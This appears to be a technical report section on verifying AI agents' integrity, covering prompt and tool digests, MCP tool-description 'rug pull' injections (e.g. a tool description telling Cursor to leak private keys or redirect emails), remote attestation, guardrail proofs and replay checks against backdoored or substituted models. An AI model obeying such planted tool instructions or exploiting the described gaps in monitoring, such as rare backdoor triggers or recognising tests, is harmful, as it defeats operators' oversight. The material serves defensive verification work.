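Checking at the start of each case works well here because the cases are short. Kaptein and colleagues have observed tasks with thousands of steps. At 40 actions a minute, a task of 6,000 actions lasts two and a half hours, so checking only at the start of each task would detect a change in the agent more slowly than checking every hour. An agent with long tasks needs both a check at the start of each task and an hourly check.

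Text can be checked quickly enough to do it often, since Zhou computed a digest of ten tools in about 5 microseconds. A program that processes 500 megabytes a second would need four seconds to check a two-gigabyte container image, but the refund agent acts every second and a half. The retailer could therefore check the prompt and tool definitions before each action and the image only at deployment, as long as nobody can change the image between deployments.

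### The gap between check and use

All these figures hold only if the checker measures what the agent is using. Often it measures a file, while the agent is using a copy it loaded earlier. Suppose an intruder edits the refund agent's prompt file at 14:03, restarts the agent so that it loads the new text, and restores the file at 14:05. The check at 15:00 and every later check will find the approved file, but the agent will follow the intruder's prompt until its next restart.

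The opposite order causes trouble too, because someone can change a file after the check and before the agent loads it. This can happen even in a launch script that appears to be careful:

```
if digest(read("prompt.txt")) == approved:
    start_agent(read("prompt.txt"))
```

The script reads the file twice, and someone could replace the file between the two reads. It is safer to read the file once and use that copy for both purposes:

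```
text = read("prompt.txt")
if digest(text) == approved:
    start_agent(text)
```

The agent now loads exactly the bytes that the script measured. Other code in the process could still alter the text in memory, but a gateway that compares the prompt in every outgoing request would detect this.

Making files read-only helps protect components that are too large to check often. If the agent's account can't write to the container's files, an intruder who takes over the agent can't change them. An engineer who wants a different prompt has to deploy a new container and pass the launch check. The case notes need a separate writable area, and urgent fixes take longer. A host administrator can still bypass the restriction.

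Neither method is enough for a component that another company can change while the agent is running, such as the refund agent's email tool.

### Tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools, which often run on another company's server. The agent's software, called the client, asks the server for its list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool in the list has a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. Each tool normally also has a plain-language description. The client passes all of this to the model, so if the email company rewrites a description, the new version can reach the refund agent.

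An early public warning about this was *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April. Its researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers, but the tool's description also told the model to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool in an extra input called "sidenote". Cursor, a popular coding agent, did so, and its confirmation window didn't show the user the keys. The researchers also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server could supply a harmless description and change it after the user had approved the tool. Willison (2025) passed on a similar warning from Elena Cross, who described a tool that looks safe on the first day and redirects a user's keys by the seventh.

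Invariant Labs also demonstrated such a change. According to PolicyLayer, a security software vendor, a server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. On its second launch, the server replaced the tool's description with instructions to forward the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. PolicyLayer classes this as research, not an attack on real users.

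In another of Invariant Labs' experiments, the description of the tool for adding numbers included an instruction to send all emails to the attacker's address. Cursor followed the instruction, using a trusted email tool whose description hadn't changed. A new tool can therefore alter what an agent does with its approved tools, even if the agent never calls the new one. The retailer has to compare the agent's complete tool list with the approved list and treat any extra tool as a mismatch.

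Invariant Labs recommended that clients store a digest of each approved tool description and check it before using the tool. A small open-source program, *mcpseal*, does this. It records a digest of each tool's name, description and inputs in a file, starts the servers through its own proxy, and blocks a tool when its digest changes. Anyone who can edit that file, or the setting that directs the client to the proxy, can defeat the check, so the agent should not have write access to either.

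The digest has to cover everything the model or the client uses. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by jkelly-dev1, a digest of only what the approval window displayed caught one case in eight. For tools whose code is private, Zhou uses a digest of the name, version and interface, so an implementer should make sure it also includes the plain-language description. Tools can also carry labels that mark them as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls these labels hints and requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. If a client skips human confirmation for read-only tools, changing a tool's label could remove that confirmation, so the digest should cover the labels too.

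The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, makes comparison easier in some ways. Its changelog recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order, which is meant to help clients store and reuse lists but also prevents mismatches caused by reordering. Clients can also subscribe to notices of changes to the list. The project's announcement explains that gateways can now read a tool's name from a request's header and decide whether to allow the request. This helps a gateway block an unapproved tool, but it doesn't reveal that a tool's description has been rewritten, because the name stays the same. The changelog doesn't mention signing tool definitions or fixing them to an approved version, so the retailer still has to do the comparison.

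Under the new rules, each list comes with a lifetime during which a client may reuse it. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes this lifetime as an estimate, not a guarantee. A server may change its tools before the lifetime ends, and if it offers change notices, it should then send one. An honest operator will probably have the server do so, but a malicious one has no reason to. The official Python software sets the lifetime to zero by default (Model Context Protocol, *Caching hints*), so a client may fetch the list every time it needs it, and a changed description could reach the model almost at once.

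To avoid depending on notices, the retailer can have the client or the gateway compare every list it fetches with the approved one, then pass the model the exact copy it checked. A later change on the server can't reach the model until the next fetch, which triggers another comparison. A separate monitor that fetches its own copy gives weaker evidence, because McCaffrey's rules allow lists to differ between users, and a malicious server could send the approved list to the monitor and another to the agent. Long lists may arrive in several pages that aren't guaranteed to be consistent with each other, so the client should assemble the whole list before comparing it.

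Comparing descriptions detects changed wording, new inputs and extra tools. It can't detect instructions that were already in the description when the retailer approved it, or new code behind the same description. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a trusted set of software packages, stole developers' credentials. A tool package could also turn harmful without any change to its description. A digest of the code would reveal the change, but only for tools the retailer runs itself. A publisher's signature would be less useful, because a publisher that had turned malicious could sign the new version too.

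Most mismatches will have innocent causes. *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a blog post on trackr.live, gives the example of a developer whose package update sets off an alarm for three tools because the maintainer has reworded their descriptions. There is little research on how companies cope with such alarms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems, and classed 11 as studies of attacks, 12 as defences and only 2 as work on operations. The retailer can check each alarm against its list of planned updates. A match makes an innocent explanation more likely, but someone still has to read the new description, because an attacker who controls the package can put a malicious description in an ordinary release.

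## Proving to an outside party what is running

The retailer runs all of these comparisons itself, which is fine while only the retailer needs the answer. Suppose its payment provider asks for evidence, before paying out a refund, that the agent making the request is the one in approval record No. 112. A report from the retailer's own checker giving the manifest digest as 9f2c…41e7 would not prove this. The retailer controls the checker and its signing key, so it could send the same report while running a different agent.

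*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Nguyen and Husain, whose check runs inside the agent's process, say that a full system would let a remote party check the measurements before trusting the agent.

Remote attestation proves to an outside party what is running by keeping the signing key in hardware, out of the operator's control. The hardware uses the key to sign statements about what the machine has loaded. The operator owns or rents the machine but can't make it sign a false statement, at least not by ordinary means.

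### A random value and a signed report

For the refund agent, remote attestation could work as follows:

1. The payment provider generates a random value, known as a nonce, and sends it to the machine that runs the agent.
2. The hardware, which measured the software as it loaded, signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce.
3. The machine returns the report, along with certificates that link the signing key to the chip maker.
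4. The provider checks the signature and the certificates, and checks that the chip maker has not revoked them.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it just sent.
6. It compares the measurement with the value it expects.
7. If every check passes, it accepts refund requests from the agent. Otherwise it refuses them.

The report has this form:

report = Sign_K(m, n, d)

K is the hardware's private key, m is the measurement, n is the nonce, and d is a short field the running program can fill in. Without the nonce, the retailer could save a genuine report in March and keep resending it for the rest of the year.

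Even with valid reports, the retailer could answer the provider's challenges from a machine running the approved software and issue refunds from another. To prevent this, the approved program can create a key pair in its own protected memory and put a digest of the public key in d. The provider then accepts refund requests only over a connection that uses this key. The other machine can't open such a connection unless the approved program reveals the private key.

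In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defined a common vocabulary for these exchanges in RFC 9334. The document distinguishes the verifier, which checks the report, from the relying party, which acts on the result, so the payment provider could leave the checking to a specialist. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists RFC 9334 as informational and RFC 9711, which defines a standard format for the signed claims, as a proposed standard.

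### Recording software and isolating it

Two kinds of hardware can produce these reports. The first is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs and servers. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a digest of the next one before running it. The TPM combines each digest with the value already in a register, as in the hash chain of a log. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading without restarting the machine. The machine also keeps a readable list of what it loaded. The verifier recomputes the register value from this list and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that Linux can extend the list to files that programs open later. The verifier can then check each entry against a rule, such as one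 that rejects library versions with known vulnerabilities.

A TPM records the software a machine loads but doesn't protect that software afterwards. If an administrator alters the refund agent in memory, the TPM's register stays the same.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) also isolates what it measures. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps other software out, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer). The administrator can still switch the agent off but can't read or alter it. Ganesan ranks TEEs above TPMs for this reason. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, so existing software is easier to move into them. AWS's Nitro Enclaves work similarly, but the isolation depends on AWS's hypervisor, so an outsider has to trust AWS.

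The basic measurement of a TEE covers only what it contained at launch, so *attestation* based on it doesn't show what the TEE contains an hour later. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes only that a system which passes the checks was launched with the approved software. To cover files that the agent opens later, the retailer could keep a TPM-style list inside an isolated virtual machine.

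### From the chip to the prompt

An agent has several layers, and the evidence for each depends on the layer beneath it. The table assumes that the retailer runs its agent in an isolated virtual machine.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Certificates from the chip maker | Undiscovered flaws in the chip |
| System image | The hardware's measurement at launch | Files that the system reads later |
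| Agent software | A launch policy that lists the approved container's digest | Code that the agent downloads after it starts |
| Model weights | A digest that the measured software computes while loading them | Weights on a provider's machines |
| Prompt and tool descriptions | A digest that the measured software computes while loading them | Text that the software reads without measuring |
| Remote tools | The requests and replies that the measured software handles | The code on the other company's server |

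According to Imamura, the host gives the virtual machine a launch policy that lists permitted container images, and the hardware includes the policy's digest in its report. Software inside the machine checks the policy against that digest and starts only a container that the policy permits. The verifier therefore compares three values with the ones it expects: the measurement of the virtual machine, the digest of the policy, and the container digest inside the policy.

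The measurements often leave out the prompt. Suppose the refund agent's program is in the measured container but reads its prompt from a shared drive, and an engineer changes the prompt to allow refunds of $500. The processor, system image and container are still the approved ones, so the report is valid and the payment provider accepts it. The report proves which program is running, but doesn't reveal that the program is following instructions nobody approved.

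The retailer could put the prompt inside the container, so that any edit changes the container's digest, but it would then have to publish a new expected value after every edit. Alternatively, the measured program could compute a digest of the prompt as it loads it and include the digest in the signed report. The payment provider knows which program computed this digest, so it can rely on the digest if someone has checked that the program measures the same text it sends to the model. Tools need to be measured the same way because, as Zhou points out, an agent in a TEE can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing.

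Several agents can share one virtual machine. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the Trusted Agent Platform, a design that measures each agent and combines the resulting digests into a single attested identity. The retailer would also want to keep the separate digests so that it could trace a mismatch to one agent.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A company may not want to reveal its agent to outsiders. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove only that an agent's response passed through a particular guardrail. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its tool calls.

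The guardrail is public. A wrapper program, also public, contains the guardrail and passes messages to and from the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail when it starts, and the wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE does not measure. For each response, the TEE signs a report containing the measurement and this value:

d = H( user's message, response )

The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, recomputes d from the conversation, and checks the signature. The developer can't return a response that skipped the guardrail, because no valid report would match it. Since d covers the user's message, a user who suspects the developer of reusing an old response can add a random phrase to the question.

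Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and AWS Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They altered a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100, and the response in another 100, and the user's checks caught every change. This confirms that they implemented the cryptography correctly. None of these trials tested whether an attacker could get harmful text past the guardrail.

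Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, although the times varied widely. Producing a report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour (about $138 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $7.50 a month) for a small ordinary server that could run the agent. The TEE needs a larger machine because it has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory.

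Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should present a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also practise against it until harmful responses get through, and each of these responses would come with a valid proof. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept prompts and other text from the developer but no executable code.

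The retailer could use this design for its refund cap. It would publish the program that applies the cap, run it in a TEE, and attach a report to each refund request. The payment provider would then know that the $180 refund had passed the cap check. But the retailer's prompt would stay private, so the provider could not tell whether the agent was the approved one.

### Secret code and secret weights

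The payment provider can compute the expected measurement itself if the software is public and always builds to the same file. If the retailer keeps its agent's code secret, the provider must get the expected measurement from the retailer. A match then establishes only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same objection.

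Imamura's solution is to have public programs examine the secret code and sign what they find. Suppose the provider wants to know whether the agent's code contains certain common security faults. The retailer runs two programs, each in a TEE:

- The builder turns the source code into the finished program. It signs a certificate with the digest of the source code, the digest of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program.
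- The auditor runs agreed tests on the source code. It signs a certificate with the same two digests, the test settings and the results.

The provider receives both certificates and an ordinary attestation report from the running agent. It checks that the agent's measurement matches the one in the builder's certificate, and that both certificates contain the same source and settings digests. If both checks pass, the running agent came from the code that the auditor tested. The provider never sees the code or the finished program, but it can inspect the builder and the auditor, which must be public.

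The method also works for model weights. The auditor could run a benchmark, such as one measuring how well the model resists instructions hidden in documents, and sign a statement containing the score and the digest of the weights. A public server program would then compute the digest of the weights it loads and include it in its own report. A company that runs its own model could then prove the model's score without publishing the model.

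Imamura has built a prototype of a small part of this process. It runs inside Intel SGX, checks a Python script with the security scanner Bandit, and issues a signed audit certificate of the results. It doesn't implement the provider's side.

The value of a certificate depends on the test. Bandit looks for known patterns of insecure code, so a clean result doesn't show that the refund agent follows the refund policy. A developer can also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the relying party to specify the audits it requires in advance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests that a language model inside a TEE could inspect the secret code for backdoors and unsafe dependencies. That would cover more kinds of fault than a scanner, but the outsider would then rely on another model's assessment.

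Libraries the agent loads while running may also differ from those the auditor examined, so the platform has to measure them separately. If someone finds a flaw in the TEE that issued a certificate, the retailer has to rerun the build or audit on a repaired platform. If the new build differs from the old one, the retailer also has to redeploy the agent.

### Drafts for a common format

Attestation would be easier for outsiders to use if every company reported the same facts about its agents in the same format. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes such a format to the IETF. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a work in progress and not a standard. The version dated 5 April 2026 expires on 7 October 2026.

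In Damodaran's draft protocol, the relying party sends a nonce, and the agent answers with evidence tied to a TPM or similar hardware. The agent can instead answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, it can prove that the digest of its configuration matches one recorded at enrolment. The draft recommends rejecting answers more than 300 seconds old and, where the stakes are high, letting the relying party demand fresh evidence for each decision. A gateway can attest for simple devices that lack secure hardware, but the relying party must then trust the gateway's account of the device.

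The draft is inconsistent about what a valid answer proves. Its summary gives the aim as proving that an agent runs an authorized model and policy, but according to its threat model, the protocol does not detect if the model's weights are replaced after enrolment. The draft also describes the proof as covering the correct execution of a task, which is a much larger claim than that a digest matches. An implementer would have to decide exactly what the proof covers before anyone could rely on it. Damodaran's prototype took about 187 milliseconds per proof, a figure the draft describes as preliminary.

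Another draft, by Messous (2026), proposes using the tokens defined in RFC 9711 for AI agents, in response to risks such as tampering with an agent's model. The February version expired in August. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) covers signed records of what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result. A later version (Sokolov, 2026) treats such a record as a self-report until someone ties it to separately checked evidence about the platform. For the retailer, this would mean linking the log entry for the 14:02 refund to an attestation of the machine that wrote it.

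### Proof by computation

Cryptography can also prove, without special hardware, what a program did. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) runs a program and produces a proof that this exact program turned certain inputs into a certain output. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the program or seeing its private inputs.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that uses a zkVM. BAID derives an agent's identifier from its program, a digest of its configuration, its owner's identifier and its name. The owner registers these on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, so that others can look up the expected values. The agent then proves that the person operating it matches the owner's stored face data, that its configuration matches the registered digest, and that it used the registered program for each turn of its work. Each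 proof also checks the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a turn.

Lin and colleagues measured the cost on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Stage | Running the program | Making the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms |
| First turn of work | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms |
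| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms |

The five proofs took about 162 seconds in total. Proving a turn took at least 1,900 times as long as running it. If each of the refund agent's ten actions per case counted as a turn, a case that now takes 15 seconds would need about six and a half minutes of proving. The retailer could use faster machines and work on several cases at once, but each proof within a case has to wait for the previous one. Checking a proof takes little computation by comparison, so the method could suit a rare and valuable action such as a large bank transfer.

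These times don't include proving the language model's computation. The agent calls a remote model, and BAID proves only that the reply came over an authenticated connection to the provider's server. The proof of the owner's identity shows that two sets of face measurements are alike, but it doesn't cover the camera that supplies one of them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that a proof about a piece of code doesn't show that the agent now answering is running that code. BAID partly avoids this problem by proving individual runs, as long as the recipient rejects any output without a proof.

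### A different proof for each part

No single verification method suits every part of an agent, so VET, a system by Grigor and colleagues, allows a different method for each part. It starts from an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how an outsider can verify each of them. The agent's identifier is the digest of this document, so changing a model or a verification method creates a new identifier.

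They compare the methods as follows, with costs as rough multiples of the time without a proof:

| Method | Best suited to | Who or what the outsider trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on the operator's machine | Models and tools that run there | The TEE and its maker | 1 to 1.3 times |
| TEE that relays messages | Remote services with public data | The TEE, its maker and the remote service | About the same |
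| Several parties repeat the work | Small programs that always give the same output | A majority of those parties | One run per party |
| Cryptographic proof | Very small models and tools | The cryptography | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Web Proof | Remote services with private data | A notary and the remote service | 2 to 5 times |

A Web Proof works with an ordinary encrypted connection to a website or model provider. An independent computer, the notary, helps set up the connection so that the operator can't complete it alone. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a commitment to them. The operator can later reveal selected parts, such as the model's reply, while keeping its access key hidden. The provider doesn't have to change anything, which matters because few outsiders could persuade a large AI company to do so.

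Grigor and colleagues tested Web Proofs with five hosted models. The first message took 16% to 77% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message, calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, because each request contains the whole conversation so far. They summarize the overhead as typically below three times, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. Relaying messages through a TEE added at most 18%, but an operator who broke into the TEE could read the messages.

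One trading agent used Web Proofs for messages to and from its model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a TEE relay for public market data. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when both went through a TEE relay. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally. The refund agent acts every 1.5 seconds, so the retailer would probably use Web Proofs only for the refunds themselves.

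Grigor and colleagues show that a proof combining several methods holds only against attackers whom every one of those methods can resist. For example, if the operator and the notary worked together, they could forge the model's replies, however well the agent proved its market data. VET also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent or stop an operator from running the agent several times and publishing only the answer the operator prefers.

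For the refund agent, a Web Proof could show that the retailer sent the approved prompt to the model provider and received a particular reply. To check this, the payment provider would need either to see the prompt or, if the retailer hid it, to get a further proof that the hidden text had the approved digest.

### What the outsider still has to trust

Hardware evidence depends on trusting the company that made the chip, because anyone with the maker's signing keys could certify a false report. Researchers have also published attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine forge reports from current TEEs. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the builder and the auditor. In the case of the refund agent, the payment provider likewise has more reason to believe a report from a cloud company's data centre than one from a server in the retailer's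 own building.

A program can be measured correctly and still be faulty. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a customer's email run commands, an attacker can exploit it without changing the measurement taken at launch. Expected values also become outdated. If a version that the payment provider accepted in March is found in June to have a serious vulnerability, its reports will keep passing until the provider removes that version from its list.

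The expected value may also be one that nobody has reviewed. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a TEE runs whatever code it receives, and that attestation can't establish whether the code's purpose is legitimate. The payment provider should therefore also ask for the approval record and evidence of what the approver examined.

Finally, the retailer can't attest the outside servers that run its email tool and its model. According to Zhou, a TEE is usually unavailable for models that companies reach through a provider's interface. VET assumes that the provider behaves as its interface describes. So the retailer can prove which version of the model it requested, but not which version produced the response.

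## Checking which model answers behind a provider's interface

The retailer sends its provider a model name, the prompt, the tool definitions and the customer's message, and gets text back. The retailer can't inspect the rented model, so it has to infer from the text which model answered.

### What a model name refers to

Suppose the provider offers "shop-model-latest" and "shop-model-2026-02-10". The first is a model alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. The second is a dated version, which the provider promises will always refer to the same model. The provider's reply also contains a model name, called the reported version. All three names are labels. The text of the reply comes from the weights that ran and from the serving software, which loads the weights, spreads the work across processors and picks each word.

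Logging both the requested and reported model names takes little effort and reveals changes the provider declares. If the retailer requests the alias and the reported version changes overnight from February's to May's, the provider has moved the alias. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a program for controlled experiments on agents. TRACE records both names for every run because the requested name may not correspond to a stable model. It can also run trials in random order, so that if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change affects all conditions about equally. The retailer could also randomize the order of its trials when it compares a new prompt with the old one.

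Matching names tell the retailer much less. The provider's software could simply copy the requested name into the reply, whatever model did the work.

### Claude's faults in August 2025

The service behind a name can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September that year, while customers were still requesting the same models by the same names. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

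According to status notes quoted by Willison (2025), one fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the affected models on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, which repeats a report by the trade publication InfoQ, states that one fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money, but the company said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

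Nothing in these accounts suggests that the weights changed, so even a digest of the weights would probably have matched. The faults were also intermittent, so a customer who tested the service with a few questions would probably have reached a healthy server. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running one service on three hardware platforms is difficult. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

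### Other companies serving the model

The risk grows when a company other than the developer serves the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot AI's tests of companies that serve its openly available model Kimi K2. At some of these companies, the model's tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. Differences in tool calls matter more than differences in writing style for an agent like the refund agent, which pays customers by calling a tool.

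Some intermediaries may be dishonest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) reports that the audit found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and that 45.83% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a fingerprint test, which infers the likely model from its answers. An endpoint that passes may still behave differently from the official service, so the audit also used the statistical comparison described below.

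### Replay checks

A replay check runs a recorded input again on the declared model and compares the new output with the recorded one. For the refund at 14:02, the retailer would resend the logged prompt, tool definitions and customer's message to the model version in the manifest, using the same settings. This requires the full text, not just a digest. In Zhou's design, the sender signs a digest of the input, so a compromised agent can't later invent an input that fits its output.

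A replay can reveal that a refund agent or an intermediary secretly got an answer from a cheaper model. But if the provider has moved all its customers to a substitute, the replay would reach that substitute too, and the answers would match. To check the provider, the retailer needs either answers recorded before the change or an independent copy of the original model.

When agents work in a chain, checking one by replay also depends on verifying the agents before it. Suppose one agent summarizes a complaint and the refund agent acts on the summary. If nobody can verify the first agent's output, replaying the second shows only that it handled a possibly false summary correctly. Zhou therefore recommends putting models with reproducible output in the middle of a chain and the others at the end.

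### Why identical settings can give different text

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text (not a credential, as in earlier sections). For each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the random part. The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score and the text should not vary. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model received one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different texts.

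The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number waiting can change the order in which its processors add numbers. Different chips and software versions can also change this order, which affects how the results are rounded. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can determine which one the software picks. The model continues from that token, so a reply that begins "The refund" may go on quite differently from one that begins "Your refund".

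Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, which lets a checker replay a request and compare the outputs exactly. But providers often mix several kinds of chips and software, so a checker usually has to allow for harmless differences.

### How reproducible nine models were

Zhou measured these differences for nine models from seven companies, using OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The design had 100 prompts of six types, ten repetitions of each and a temperature of 0. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, although nine models with that many prompts and repetitions would need 9,000, so the study presumably didn't run every combination. The main measure compares two answers character by character:

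match = positions with the same character / length of the longer answer

The table gives the average match between repeated answers from the same model.

| Model | Average match |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

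Answers from different providers' models had an average match of 0.114. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores are easy to distinguish from that average, but Kimi K2.5's are not, because they varied widely around 0.169.

Part of the problem is the measure itself, which compares two answers character by character. "The refund is approved" and "Your refund is approved" mean the same, but "Your" is one letter longer than "The", so the rest of the text no longer lines up. Only one of 23 positions matches, which gives a score of 0.04. Zhou also compared the words that two answers share, which separated the models slightly better.

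Zhou describes model output as nearly deterministic and cites the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that over 98% of tokens match. But their checker feeds the provider's own answer into the model and predicts each token from the text before it, so one difference doesn't affect the other predictions. When a model instead writes the whole answer again, one difference affects the tokens after it. If each token had an independent 2% chance of differing, only about 13% of 100-token answers would be identical.

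A single pass mark for all nine models works poorly. At 0.146, the best mark Zhou found for this measure, the share of honest answers that fail and the share of substitute answers that pass add up to about 43%. Zhou estimates elsewhere that only about 2% of a substitute's answers would pass a mark of this kind. If so, about 41% of honest answers would fail. For prose, Zhou suggests a pass mark of 0.10 and states that the average match between providers is well below it. But that average is 0.114, so an average answer from the wrong company's model would pass.

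The retailer should instead set the pass mark by running its own model repeatedly on its own kind of requests. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it could probably require a match far above 0.146. It should also repeat the measurement for each new model. Zhou's study included three reasoning models (Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5), which write out intermediate steps before answering, and all three scored below 0.41. The six models in Hagar's October 2026 experiment, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are newer and all ran with reasoning, so current models may well be hard to replay.

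### What a run of passed checks proves

Suppose a substitute model gives a failing answer to a share p of all prompts. As with the research assistant's 90 runs without a false alarm, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. Ruling out any p that puts this chance below a small value α gives Zhou's bound:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α

For 50 passed checks and 99% confidence (α = 0.01), the upper bound on the divergence rate is 1 − 0.01^(1/50), or 8.8% (Zhou gives 8.9%). The bound falls to 2.3% with 200 checks and 0.9% with 500. The refund agent takes 57,600 actions a day, so a substitute that passed 50 checks could still diverge on about 5,000 of them.

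The bound assumes that every check passes, but even the approved model may fail some. If rounding makes it fail 5% of checks, it will pass all 50 only 7.7% of the time. The retailer could allow some failures, but then more substitutes would pass too. The table shows how often each model would pass under three rules.

| Rule | Approved model, fails 5% of checks | Substitute, fails 10% of checks |
|---|---|---|
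| 50 checks, no failures allowed | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 50 checks, up to 6 failures allowed | 98.8% | 77% |
| 500 checks, up to 36 failures allowed | about 99% | about 2% |

The bound is also looser if the retailer allows some failures. If 6 of 50 checks fail, the true share of failing prompts could be as high as 27% at the same confidence level. Running 500 checks removes most of this uncertainty, and for the refund agent, that many checks means repeating only about twelve minutes' worth of actions.

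More checks don't help if the prompts are unlike real use. The calculation assumes that the retailer draws its test prompts at random from the kind of requests the agent receives. Checks using exam questions could pass every time even if checks using refund requests in Portuguese would fail. The provider or intermediary must also be unable to recognize a test, since it could otherwise send tests to the approved model and everything else to a cheaper one. Mixing replays of real cases into ordinary traffic makes tests harder to recognize, but an exact repeat is still recognizable, and a service that stores answers might return the old one without running any model.

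Rare triggers are a more serious gap. Suppose someone alters the model to approve any refund when a message contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one request in 10,000. A set of 50 random checks has about a 0.5% chance of including the phrase. The bound would still be correct, because it limits how often answers differ, not how much harm each difference does.

### Three kinds of altered model

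Zhou tested replay checks on small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma after training backdoors into them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and Zhou used three kinds, triggered by a keyword, a meaning or a combination of features. At temperature 0, ten checks detected 99.1% of the altered models, 25 checks detected all of them and 200 checks detected 99.1%.

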